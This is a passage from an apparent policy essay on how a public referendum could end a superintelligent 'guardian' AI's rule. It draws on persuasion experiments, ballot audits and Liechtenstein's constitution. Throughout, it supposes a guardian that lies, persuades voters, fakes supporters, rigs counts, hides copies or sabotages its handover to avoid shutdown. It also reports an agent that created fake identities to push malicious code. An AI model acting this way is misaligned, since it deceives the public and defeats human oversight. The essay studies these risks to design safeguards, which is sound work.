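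The mandate should allow the guardian to answer truthfully, because its silence can do great harm. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that somebody is building a virus that only the guardian can stop. Ending the guardian's rule does 100 units of harm if the virus is real, and keeping it does 20 units if there is no such threat. The expected harm is 10 units from ending its rule and 18 from keeping it, so sensible voters end it. If the virus is real and the guardian has to keep quiet about it, their vote leads to a catastrophe that a one-sentence warning could have prevented.

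In this example, keeping the guardian is the better choice if the chance of a virus is above about 17 percent. A warning should raise the chance above that level unless the guardian would give one more than 56 percent of the time when there was no virus. Even voters who barely trust the guardian should therefore heed its warning, which makes false warnings very useful to a guardian that wants to stay. It would be safer for the guardian to warn the human inspectors who receive its fault reports. They could examine the evidence, such as a seized sample, and publish how much of the warning they had confirmed.

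### Experiments with present AI systems

Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how far conversation alone can move opinion. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the first, in which Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support moved toward the AI's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, more than the average political advertisement achieves. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

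Lin's team ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada, 2,100 in Poland and 500 in Massachusetts, according to Scientific American. The Massachusetts group discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports an average shift of 10 points in Canada and Poland and roughly 10 to 14 points on the ballot measure.

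People may have changed their minds more about the ballot measure because most had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. A guardian that had ruled for 30 years would be as familiar as any candidate, so people's feelings about it might be hard to shift. Their beliefs about life after it left would probably be much easier to change, because few would remember life without it.

In the second study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues investigated what makes an AI persuasive. They assigned 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. For one model, a conversation moved opinion about 9 points, while a 200-word message by the same model moved it 6.1 points. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

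Larger models persuaded people more, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

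The AI was less accurate when it was more persuasive. The researchers estimated that an AI using the best combination of methods would move opinion 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at first. In those conditions, 30 percent of the AI's claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16 percent on average. But the false claims do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. A ban on lying would therefore leave a guardian with most of its power to persuade.

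Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) dispute part of this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the same instruction to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less so. They agree that the models are persuasive. Talking with an AI raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

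*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people in text conversations about British policy. The people were top performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters, including four world champions. The table shows how far each group shifted opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

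| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could barely tell whether it was truthful, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether they felt lied to.

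When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

These shifts could decide a referendum. Among people who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI. Suppose 55 percent of voters plan to end the guardian's rule, and a fifth of them have such a conversation on the eve of the vote. If 48 percent of that fifth change sides, support drops to 49.7 percent and the guardian stays. This is a high estimate of the AI's effect, because some people might have changed their answers anyway. If the conversations took place ten months earlier and only a seventh of the effect lasted, support would still be above 54 percent.

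A superintelligence might persuade people far better than these models. If the trend that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted continues, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models of early 2025 would be only about 3 points more persuasive. The trend may not hold, and some theories of communication imply hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that people will sit through long political conversations with an AI without being paid, and Vargiu and Nai point out that voters in real campaigns hear competing messages and can ignore any of them.

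A guardian would escape several of these limits. If it teaches, treats and employs people, it already talks with them every day and can repeat an argument whenever the effect wears off. It also controls much of the evidence, whereas the AIs in the experiments could only describe evidence. The experiments therefore suggest a minimum, but not a maximum, for what a guardian could do if it tried.

### Factions and false supporters

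Other groups will campaign too. Laboratories the guardian has closed and governments that want their weapons back would gain from ending it, while the firms that maintain its robots and the towns that depend on its data centres would gain from keeping it. Most of these people would believe what they said, and the mandate should leave them free to say it. Persuasive AI lets a small group with money do more, because it no longer needs thousands of willing canvassers.

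Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. It could favour whoever can afford the best systems, or it could favour the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. The second is more serious here because the guardian might supply the AI that both campaigns use. Its opponents could then have as much computing power as its supporters and still receive slightly weaker arguments.

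Campaigners could use a rival AI instead of the guardian, but part of the guardian's job is to prevent hostile AI. A guardian that wanted to stay in place could call any capable campaign tool a threat. Occasionally it would be right, because a rival AI might have its own reasons for wanting the guardian gone. A human court should decide which systems the campaigns may use, with advice from people who do not rely on the guardian's assessment.

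Factions could also trigger a vote. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, argues that votes started by citizens can work as "safety valves" for public anger, and that AI will make them cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws, organizing signature drives and tailoring appeals. In a fictional example set in 2029, an AI with hidden backers finds widespread anxiety about immigration in a European country. It writes a proposal for mass deportations and gathers the signatures within days. Fake personas posing as mothers, soldiers and factory workers then argue for the proposal in thousands of online forums, and it passes with 58 percent of the vote. Every step follows the rules for citizens' initiatives, but the result sets off a constitutional crisis and violent protests.

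The signature drive is the best-supported part of that story. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI, lasting seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while the added signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

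Suppose 5 percent of the public would sign a petition for a vote on the guardian without prompting. If a campaign reached a fifth of the public and was as effective as the second experiment, it would add about 4 percentage points and nearly double the signatures. Getting sympathizers to act is ordinary organizing, and those signatures would be sincere. But the total would depend heavily on how many people the campaign could afford to contact, which is another reason to ask a random sample whether they want a vote.

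Campaigns can also invent supporters. In a forum where 55 real people want to end the guardian's rule and 45 want to keep it, 50 fake accounts on the guardian's side would make the majority look like only 37 percent of the forum. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had each participant listen to an AI persuader alongside a second AI that played a fellow listener. Participants changed their minds more when the second AI acted persuaded, and less when it did not. A faction could use fake listeners to make its own arguments more persuasive and its opponents' arguments less so.

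An AI agent has already tried something similar without being instructed to. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that, during a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. According to Pinsent Masons, the maintainer noticed the code and refused it.

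One defence would be for human officials to issue each person a single credential for public debate, which proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who. A credential that revealed names would expose the guardian's opponents to the kind of retaliation that petition signers suffered in Venezuela. Even anonymous credentials would not stop a faction from paying real people to post what an AI had written.

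### Banning the guardian's campaign

The most obvious rule would ban the guardian from campaigning, which includes urging people to keep it, running advertisements about the vote, and starting private conversations about it. The ban would do much less to limit the guardian's influence through selection or daily life. The guardian could also influence the people who influence others, for example by helping sympathetic journalists slightly faster than hostile ones.

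A ban on campaigning affects an honest guardian more than a dishonest one, which would campaign in secret. Voters might therefore remove even more good guardians for every bad one than in the earlier example of a steered vote. The ban would work better if the guardian were also designed to be indifferent to the result.

The guardian's supporters would still need someone to make their case. Publicly funded human advocates could do this, and could send the guardian written questions. Its replies should be short, public and the same for everyone. In the British experiments, a written message had about a third less effect than a conversation. Opponents can also check and rebut a fixed, public reply.

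### Equal airtime and limits on length

Broadcasters could give each side the same number of minutes. That would stop a rich faction from buying every advertisement, but it would do little about private conversations, where current AI is most persuasive. Equal time also lets the better persuader say more, as when an AI produces 294 words in an exchange and a debater writes 54.

A limit on words and speed fits the evidence better. Once the AI was limited to a person's length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. The mandate could apply such a limit to every AI that discusses the vote, if someone could enforce it on billions of private devices. A superintelligence might also be more persuasive in 50 words than today's models are in 300, so the limit that worked in this experiment might not work for long.

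The guardian's supporters could secretly run the official campaign against it and use that campaign's airtime to make bad arguments. Several groups should therefore share each side's airtime, and a human electoral commission should check the groups' members and funding.

### Warning voters

A warning takes much less effort. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short notice that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may present facts selectively. The notice roughly halved the change in their opinions without significantly lowering their trust in AI in general. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no significant further difference.

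The notice has to disclose that the AI intends to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found in an experiment with 1,500 people that this disclosure reduced the AI's persuasive effect by nearly 7 points on a 100-point scale, while a label that only identified it as an AI made no difference. Altman recommends watermarks for AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. Watermarks could help officials find false supporters, but the experiment suggests that voters who saw a watermark would be about as easy to persuade as those who didn't.

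Warnings may work less well on questions of fact. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs, and warning them that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The effect clearly weakened only when the researchers had the AI argue without evidence or reasoned replies. Orchinik and Rand, who studied contested political issues, say that warnings might affect factual beliefs differently. A vote on a guardian involves both factual questions, such as whether it has hidden a fault, and political ones, such as how much surveillance people should accept.

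Where warnings do work, they may also make people discount an honest speaker. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting economic misconceptions among people who saw it as politically biased. A faction could use this against a good guardian by calling it biased just before it reported a real danger, so the notice should appear on campaign material from both sides but not on findings that the inspectors have confirmed.

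### An AI adviser for each side

Voters could hear from two AI advisers that argue opposite sides and try to expose each other's mistakes. Experiments with this setup also provide some of the best evidence on whether AI persuasion still works when people also hear a competing message. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 over 896 sessions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with two opposing advisers, but fell from 61.4 to 60 percent with a single adviser, which argued for the right answer in about half the sessions.

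When people started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent kept the right answer. If the guardian's side had a capable adviser and its opponents had none, voters might be better off with no adviser at all.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar benefit on little-known scientific topics. Across five experiments with 507 human decisions, reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting was most accurate, at 65.3 percent. Weaker AI models gained no comparable benefit from debates in most settings, so voters should not let their own AI assistants do the judging.

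Both experiments used questions with known answers and advisers of equal ability. A referendum on ending a guardian would have no known right answer, and no ordinary AI could argue as well as the guardian. A second superintelligence could, but it would be as dangerous as the first and would have no mandate. Two copies of the guardian could argue equally well, but they would probably share its goals and blind spots.

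It would be better to keep the guardian out of the debate and give both sides the same adviser, a weaker model that people have studied for years. Each side's adviser could search the inspectors' files and would have to cite them. The debate would be fair, but neither adviser could reveal a danger that only the guardian understood, and both would repeat any false data the guardian had put in the files.

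### A citizens' panel that writes the voter guide

In 2010 Oregon began using panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters to study measures on the state ballot. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel questions both campaigns and outside experts for several days, then writes a one-page statement, which the state prints in its voters' pamphlet. Unlike the citizens' assembly discussed earlier, the panel only informs the voters, who still decide.

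John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and other researchers found that voters who read the statements learned from them. In the first year, however, a measure on longer mandatory prison sentences passed with about 57 percent of the vote even though the panel had opposed it by 21 votes to 3. In a survey experiment, people who read the panel's statement became much less likely to support the measure, but many voters never read it, and some who did may have disagreed with it.

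Before a vote on the guardian, a panel could question the inspectors, send written questions to the guardian and list the claims that both sides accept. But a panel is small, so anyone trying to mislead it would have few people to persuade. Suppose the guardian had a 30 percent chance of misleading any one panel. If nine panels on different continents worked separately and the voter guide printed all nine statements, the guardian would have about a 10 percent chance of misleading a majority of them, assuming the outcomes were independent. If the same trick worked on every panel, the chance would still be 30 percent.

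The panels should be diverse, and their members should record their opinions before they talk. In Carro and colleagues' uniform groups, outnumbered members were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in diverse groups. People who grew up with the same tutoring software may be more alike than their ages and nationalities suggest, so the organizers should also balance the panels by how much contact their members have had with the guardian.

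### A quiet period

Many countries forbid campaigning on the last day or two before an election. A ban of a few days could give officials time to expose a forged recording. Altman cites one that spread in the last days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. But a short ban would do little to undo persuasion, because the effects of a conversation last much longer.

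In the earlier example, persuasion on the eve of the vote moved 5.3 percent of the electorate to the guardian's side. If about 40 percent of the effect survives a month, a month of silence would reduce that shift to about 2 percent, and 53 percent would still vote to end the guardian's rule. Ten months would reduce it to less than 1 percent. But true arguments would probably fade from memory too, and the guardian would keep running people's schools and hospitals the whole time.

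A long ban on all political talk would also be oppressive, and only the guardian could enforce it worldwide, by listening to everyone. The quiet period should therefore apply to the guardian, paid campaigns and any AI that starts a conversation about the vote, but leave people free to argue with one another. A month seems reasonable, and the voter guide should arrive at the start so that people can read it without competing advertisements. If the guardian reported a new danger during that month, the inspectors could still publish what they had confirmed, but opponents would need an equal chance to reply, even if a court had to grant the one postponement it is allowed.

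## Counting the ballots and carrying out a decision to end

A quiet month before the vote does little good if the guardian counts the ballots. The guardian has a stake in the result, so people would learn almost nothing from a total it announced, even though it could count eight billion ballots faster and more accurately than any human organization. In the earlier example without steering, a vote to keep the guardian lowered the chance that it was bad from 10 percent to about 4 percent. But a bad guardian counting the ballots would announce a victory every time. After an announced victory, the chance that the guardian is bad would then be 10.5 percent, slightly higher than before the vote.

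### Paper ballots and human counters

A count without the guardian needs paper ballots, people to count them by hand, and observers from both campaigns. Paper leaves a record that software cannot rewrite. With one polling station for every 1,000 voters, 8 billion voters would need 8 million stations. Four counters at each station would mean 32 million people, or one voter in 250. A team counting 500 ballots an hour would finish in two hours.

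The counters and observers at each station should sign the tally when they finish, pin a copy to the door and give one to each campaign. The totals may have to travel over networks the guardian runs, and the signed copies let anyone check that a station's figure arrived unchanged.

Suppose 8 billion people vote, and they end the guardian's rule by 52 to 48 percent. To reverse that result, a forger would have to switch more than 160 million ballots. If observers would notice more than 100 switched ballots at any one polling station, the forger would have to tamper with more than 1.6 million stations. Swapping ballots would be far easier if they were stored in a few thousand warehouses before the count, so people should count them at the polling stations on the night of the vote.

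Attacks can also begin before anyone votes. *Securing the Vote* (2018), a report by a scientific committee of the US National Academies, lists altered registration data, false information about polling places, and disruptions to the mail. A guardian that ran the postal service could do all of this without altering a ballot, so human officials would have to run the voter roll and deliver the election mail as well.

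### How a risk-limiting audit works

Tired people miscount ballots, and observers may miss the errors. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner actually won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they recount every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand.

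Suppose officials report that 60 percent voted to end the guardian's rule, and the risk limit is 5 percent. The auditors keep a score that starts at 1. Each ballot for ending multiplies the score by 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, and each ballot for keeping multiplies it by 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. They accept the result when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the first 100 ballots split 60 to 40, the score is about 7.5, so they keep drawing. If 150 ballots split 90 to 60, the score is 20.5, and they can stop. If the guardian had really tied or won, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 would be at most 5 percent.

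| Reported share for ending the guardian's rule | Ballots the auditors can expect to draw |
|---|---|
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 600 |
| 52% | 3,800 |
| 50.5% | 60,000 |

These numbers assume that the reported result is accurate, and they hardly depend on how many people voted. The National Academies likewise note that an audit of tens of millions of ballots may need to examine only several hundred. A world vote could use a much stricter risk limit. At 0.1 percent, auditors would draw about 350 ballots for a 60 percent result. If ending the guardian's rule requires 60 percent of the vote, auditors must test the result against 60 percent instead of 50, and a reported 62 percent would take about 3,600 ballots.

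The audit compares the reported result with the paper ballots, so it will confirm a forged result if somebody has already swapped the ballots. It also fails if the guardian knows in advance which ballots the auditors will draw. Officials should choose the ballots by rolling dice in public, after both campaigns have sealed the boxes.

### Why people should not vote online

Online voting would be cheaper and reach people who live far from a polling station, but in 2018 the National Academies advised against returning marked ballots over the internet because no known technology could guarantee their security. They were worried about human attackers, and the case against online voting has become much stronger since.

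In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest network test so far in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The test used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

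The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Election servers would have defenders, but they would also be the most valuable target in the world, and the attacker might be a superintelligence that had designed them. Factions would have capable tools too. In 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability. The AI Security Institute has since measured a narrower gap, although it warns that this may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability.

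Online voting would be risky even with cryptography that lets each voter check that the system recorded their vote correctly. The voter would make that check on a phone or computer that the guardian may have built. One successful break-in could also change all 160 million votes at once.

The same worry applies to the electoral authorities' digital signatures on a declaration. The authorities should also read the result aloud in public, so that a forged declaration would contradict what millions of people had heard.

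### Can a ballot be secret from the guardian?

A paper ballot keeps a vote secret from the voter's neighbours, but the guardian might have sensors in the polling station, in voters' clothes or in the artificial organs it maintains. It could also identify voters from fingerprints or handwriting on ballots it obtained later. It might not need any of this evidence, because it knows each voter well enough to guess how they voted.

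If the guardian can see votes, it can reward or punish people for how they vote, which gives a frightened opponent a reason to vote to keep it. Suppose instead that it can't see votes but predicts 95 percent of them correctly from what people read, buy and say. An opponent then gains nothing by voting to keep it, because the guardian never learns of the vote and its prediction stays the same. Prediction therefore puts little pressure on the vote itself but a lot on how people behave before it, since the way to escape punishment is to look like a supporter all year round.

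Voters also have to believe that their ballots are secret. If 54 percent of voters want to end the guardian's rule but fear leads one in ten of those voters to choose to keep it, only 48.6 percent vote to end it, even if nobody is watching. The guardian should therefore withdraw its sensors from polling places some weeks before the vote, and people from both campaigns should search the rooms and build the booths from simple materials such as wood and cloth. Voters could mark their ballots with a stamp instead of a pen, and officials could burn the ballots after the audit and any court challenges are over.

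Published totals can also reveal how people voted. If all 40 voters in a village vote to end the guardian's rule, the guardian can tell from the total how each of them voted. Mixing their ballots with those of several neighbouring villages before the count would hide this, but someone would have to carry the boxes some distance first.

None of these measures could guarantee secrecy from a superintelligence. For example, a voter with a guardian-made heart has to bring it into the polling place. The best protection for such voters may be a rule that forbids the guardian from keeping any record of individual political opinions, with inspectors who look for signs that it treats likely opponents worse.

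### Four things that "end" could mean

If a sound count shows that voters have chosen to end the guardian's rule, electoral authorities sign the declaration. The guardian then complies, if its design works as intended. The steps it must take depend on what "ending its rule" means in the mandate.

| Outcome | What happens | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The guardian stops acting for a fixed period but stays intact | People suspect a fault and want time to investigate | Whoever can restart it holds enormous power |
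| Narrower mandate | It gives up some powers and keeps others | It does its job but interferes too much | A bad guardian keeps a foothold |
| Replacement | A new guardian takes over | People want protection but distrust this machine | The old guardian may help to build the new one and pass on its flaws |
| Full dissolution | Humans take over every task and destroy all copies | The danger has passed, or people would rather face it themselves | Nobody may be ready |

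A narrower mandate would change the guardian's rule without ending it, so people who wanted the guardian gone would feel cheated if officials treated their vote as support for one. People who object to any guardian would have a similar complaint about replacement, because they would get another one. Suspension works well as a first step, but as a final outcome it would leave the world unprotected and the guardian still in existence.

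### When a majority rejects every option

The obvious remedy is to put several options on the ballot, but there may be no option that a majority prefers to all the others. Suppose voters rank three options as follows.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Keep | Replace | Dissolve |
| 33% | Replace | Dissolve | Keep |
| 32% | Dissolve | Keep | Replace |

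Voters prefer dissolving the guardian to keeping it by 65 to 35, replacing it to dissolving it by 68 to 32, and keeping it to replacing it by 67 to 33. Each option therefore loses to another by about two to one, even though every voter's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described cycles like this one. No method of counting can remove them, because they come from the voters' preferences.

The order of the votes then determines the outcome. If the ballot asks only whether to keep or end the guardian, and people vote for whichever answer includes their first choice, ending wins by 65 to 35. A later vote between replacement and dissolution goes to replacement, even though 67 percent of voters would rather have kept the old guardian. If voters expect this result, those whose first choice is dissolution will vote to keep the guardian, and it will survive by 67 to 33.

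A voting cycle needs a fairly even three-way split, and real opinion may not divide that way. But the guardian could survive by encouraging such a split, since it only has to keep its opponents divided over what should follow it.

### Liechtenstein's two procedures

Liechtenstein probably has the closest existing model of a public vote to end a ruler's power. Its constitution lets 1,500 citizens start either of two procedures (Constitute Project, *Liechtenstein 1921 (rev. 2020)*, English text). Both date from a reform that the princely family itself proposed. Voters approved it in 2003 with 64.3 percent in favor on a turnout of 87.7 percent, according to the Princely House of Liechtenstein's *The Liechtenstein Constitution*.

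Article 13ter provides for a vote of no confidence in the prince. Parliament makes a recommendation and orders a referendum. If the motion passes, it goes to the prince's family, which decides what to do under its own House Law. The official German text, the Liechtensteinisches Landesgesetzblatt's *Hausgesetz des Fürstlichen Hauses Liechtenstein* (1993), requires the votes of two thirds of all family members entitled to vote to remove the prince, so anyone who fails to reply in effect votes for him. The family may also decide only to warn him. If it reaches no decision within six months, the motion fails. The prince cannot vote on the matter. The public cannot change these rules because the House Law exempts itself from the country's constitution.

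Article 113 of Liechtenstein's constitution lets the people vote to abolish the monarchy. If they do, parliament has to draft a republican constitution and put it to a referendum between one and two years later. Every other constitutional amendment needs the prince's assent, but Article 112 exempts this one. Article 10 prevents the prince from using emergency decrees to restrict either procedure. gesetze.li's *Verfassung* (1921), the official German text, still had this two-stage procedure as of January 2026.

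The family therefore makes the final decision on whether a prince stays, but the people can abolish the monarchy. A guardian's mandate should copy Article 113, because under an equivalent of Article 13ter the guardian's own subsystems would consider the public's complaint and report back in six months. The mandate should also copy the protection against emergency decrees, since a guardian could always find an emergency to justify one.

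It would be dangerous to copy the part of Article 113 that lets the prince submit a constitution of his own for the later referendum. The voting cycle shows how he could use it. Suppose parliament's draft stands for dissolving the guardian. If it is the only draft, it needs an absolute majority, and it wins by 65 to 35. Now the ruler adds a draft that stands for replacement. Under Article 113, each citizen then has two votes to share between the three constitutions, and the two with the most votes go to a run-off 14 days later. If people vote for their top two choices, replacement gets votes from 68 percent of them, keeping the ruler from 67 percent and dissolution from 65 percent. Dissolution drops out, and the ruler wins the run-off against his own draft by 67 to 33.

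His opponents could defeat the trick with one of their own. If slightly more than 3 percent of all voters, drawn from those who most want replacement, voted to send keeping and dissolution to the run-off instead, replacement would be eliminated. Dissolution, which these voters prefer to keeping the ruler, would then win. But nobody should have to vote for a ruler to remove him, and a superintelligence would be better at such tactics than the public. The guardian should not be allowed to put a plan on the ballot, directly or through officials who depend on it.

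### Leaving without a plan

The British referendum of June 2016 had only one stage, in which voters chose whether to remain in the European Union or leave it, and 51.9 percent chose to leave. Leaving could have meant staying in the single market, keeping a customs union, signing a looser trade deal or having no deal at all. Parliament had not agreed on any of these when the government gave formal notice in March 2017, which set a two-year deadline for leaving.

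In early 2019 the House of Commons rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times. On 27 March it voted on eight alternatives and rejected them all, and on 1 April it rejected four more proposals, some of them repeats. Britain left in January 2020, after three postponements. These votes illustrate how a majority for leaving can exist without a majority for any particular way of leaving. They do not establish that opinion ran in a cycle, and they were votes by members of Parliament, not by the electorate.

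Britain and Liechtenstein also had different defaults. If Britain had reached its deadline without an agreement or a postponement, it would have left with no deal. In Liechtenstein, voters who reject parliament's draft would presumably keep the monarchy they had voted to abolish. Neither default is attractive for ending a guardian's rule. Under the British one, its rule would stop even if nobody had arranged to watch for plagues. Under Liechtenstein's, it would stay whenever people disagreed about the alternative, so it could remain in power however many times they voted to end it.

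It seems better to make human agencies responsible for a standing dissolution plan than to require a complete plan from anyone who wants to call an ending vote. That requirement would favor the guardian, because its opponents lack the information and staff to write one. The agencies would revise the standing plan every five years and test it through partial handovers, and "End" on the ballot would mean that plan. After a vote to end the guardian's rule, people could still propose a replacement or a narrower mandate, but dissolution would go ahead unless one of these won a majority against the standing plan. In the three-way example, replacement would win, so even this rule can leave most voters wishing they had kept the guardian, though they would have known the default when they voted.

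### A handover in stages

The standing plan has to set the order in which the guardian loses its powers. It should lose the powers that would help it resist before the ones that keep people alive.

| When | What the guardian gives up | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | Armed robots, robot factories, schools, communications, the ability to copy itself | Regional governments; engineers disable most of the robots |
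| First year | Power grids, ordinary hospital services, decisions to close laboratories | Public agencies and courts |
| Second year | Detection of engineered viruses and hostile AI, care of people who depend on its technology | Several separate human agencies |
| After a confirming vote | Its remaining copies | Nobody |

Detection comes late because it is the hardest task to learn and the most dangerous to interrupt. For most of the second year, the human agencies should run their own detectors alongside the guardian's. Inspectors could test them by hiding 20 harmless samples in the mail. An agency that misses one sample in five would find all 20 only about 1 percent of the time. If an agency fails, the guardian could continue detection for another six months at most. Without such a limit, anyone who wanted to keep the guardian could make the agencies fail.

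The confirming vote should come about a year after the declaration. By then people would have seen human agencies do part of the work, and they could still give the guardian its powers back. Voters would have new evidence to consider, unlike in a repeat of the same question three months later. But the delay also gives the guardian's supporters a motive to make the first year go badly, so a court should be able to postpone the vote briefly if somebody has sabotaged the handover. The guardian should not regain any power in the meantime.

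Until that vote, nobody should destroy anything that people could not rebuild. Even after people confirm the ending, they may want to keep one sealed copy in case they need the guardian again. But a faction could steal it. Suppose the chance of needing the copy is 10 percent in the first year after the handover and halves each year, and that having it would then prevent 100 units of harm. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance each year of a theft that would do 300 units of harm. Keeping the copy prevents 10 units of expected harm in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, while the risk of theft adds 3 units each year. On these figures, people should destroy the copy after two years.

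A faction might also seize what the guardian leaves behind. Whoever inherited all its sensors and robots would be nearly as powerful as the guardian, without its mandate. Disabling most of the robots would leave less to seize. The plan should also give detection, physical force and control of the laboratories to three separate bodies in different parts of the world, and require two of them to agree before anyone closes a laboratory by force. If each has a 5 percent chance of falling under a faction's control, and these chances are independent, the chance that the faction controls at least two is 0.7 percent. The chance that it controls at least one is still 14 percent, so courts need the authority to replace a body's leaders quickly. People who manage the handover should not be able to hold office in any of the three bodies for ten years afterwards.

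### Does delay let the guardian undo the result?

A two-year handover would leave the guardian with access to the world's defences after it had lost the vote. It could use that time to hide a copy of itself, win over the officials who are supposed to replace it, or let an outbreak spread far enough to frighten everyone before the confirming vote. Anyone who voted to end its rule because they believed it was dangerous will probably object to leaving it with that access. On this view, the guardian should stop on the day of the declaration.

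Stopping at once is safest if the guardian is bad and human agencies are ready, but officials will often be unsure of both. Suppose there is a 57 percent chance after the vote that the guardian is bad, as in the earlier example without steering. If it stops immediately, there is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that human agencies are not ready to prevent. That chance halves with every six months of preparation. Each month before it stops, a bad guardian has a 2 percent chance of undoing the result, or 0.5 percent if it gave up its robots and its control of communications at the start. The table adds the two risks, with both disasters counted as equally harmful.

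| Length of handover | Combined risk if the guardian keeps its force until the end | Combined risk if it gives up force at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 6 months | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| 12 months | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| 24 months | 23.8% | 8.3% |
| 36 months | 29.9% | 9.9% |

With these invented figures, the objection holds for a slow handover in which the guardian keeps all its powers. A three-year handover of that kind is about as risky as stopping at once. If the guardian gives up the use of force at the start, the best length for the handover is just under two years, and the combined risk falls to less than a third of the risk with no handover. This assumes that human police can use force competently from the first weeks, which is a good reason to rehearse that part of the plan most often.

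The delay after the vote may also help the guardian less than it seems to. A guardian that can predict individual votes will usually know long before the count that it is going to lose, and if it means to resist, it will already have prepared. Abolishing the delay would not take away the years it had to prepare before the vote.

The timetable should still depend on why people ended the guardian's rule. In the example where the guardian keeps its force, the best handover shortens from about a year to about seven months if a court has found a serious breach of the mandate and people are 90 percent sure that the guardian is bad. The mandate could include a faster schedule for such cases. Under that schedule, human agencies would take over detection before they are fully ready, and people would accept a higher risk of missing a plague.

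## Is a vote to keep the guardian free consent?

A dissolution plan matters even if voters never use it, because it determines what they risk by voting to end the guardian's rule. If they expect plague and poverty to follow, they may vote to keep the guardian for much the same reason that a hostage cooperates. The argument that such a vote is not free consent has four steps:

1. A person's agreement counts as consent only if they could have refused at a tolerable cost.
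2. People who refuse the guardian lose their safety and much of their health and wealth.
3. That cost is intolerable.
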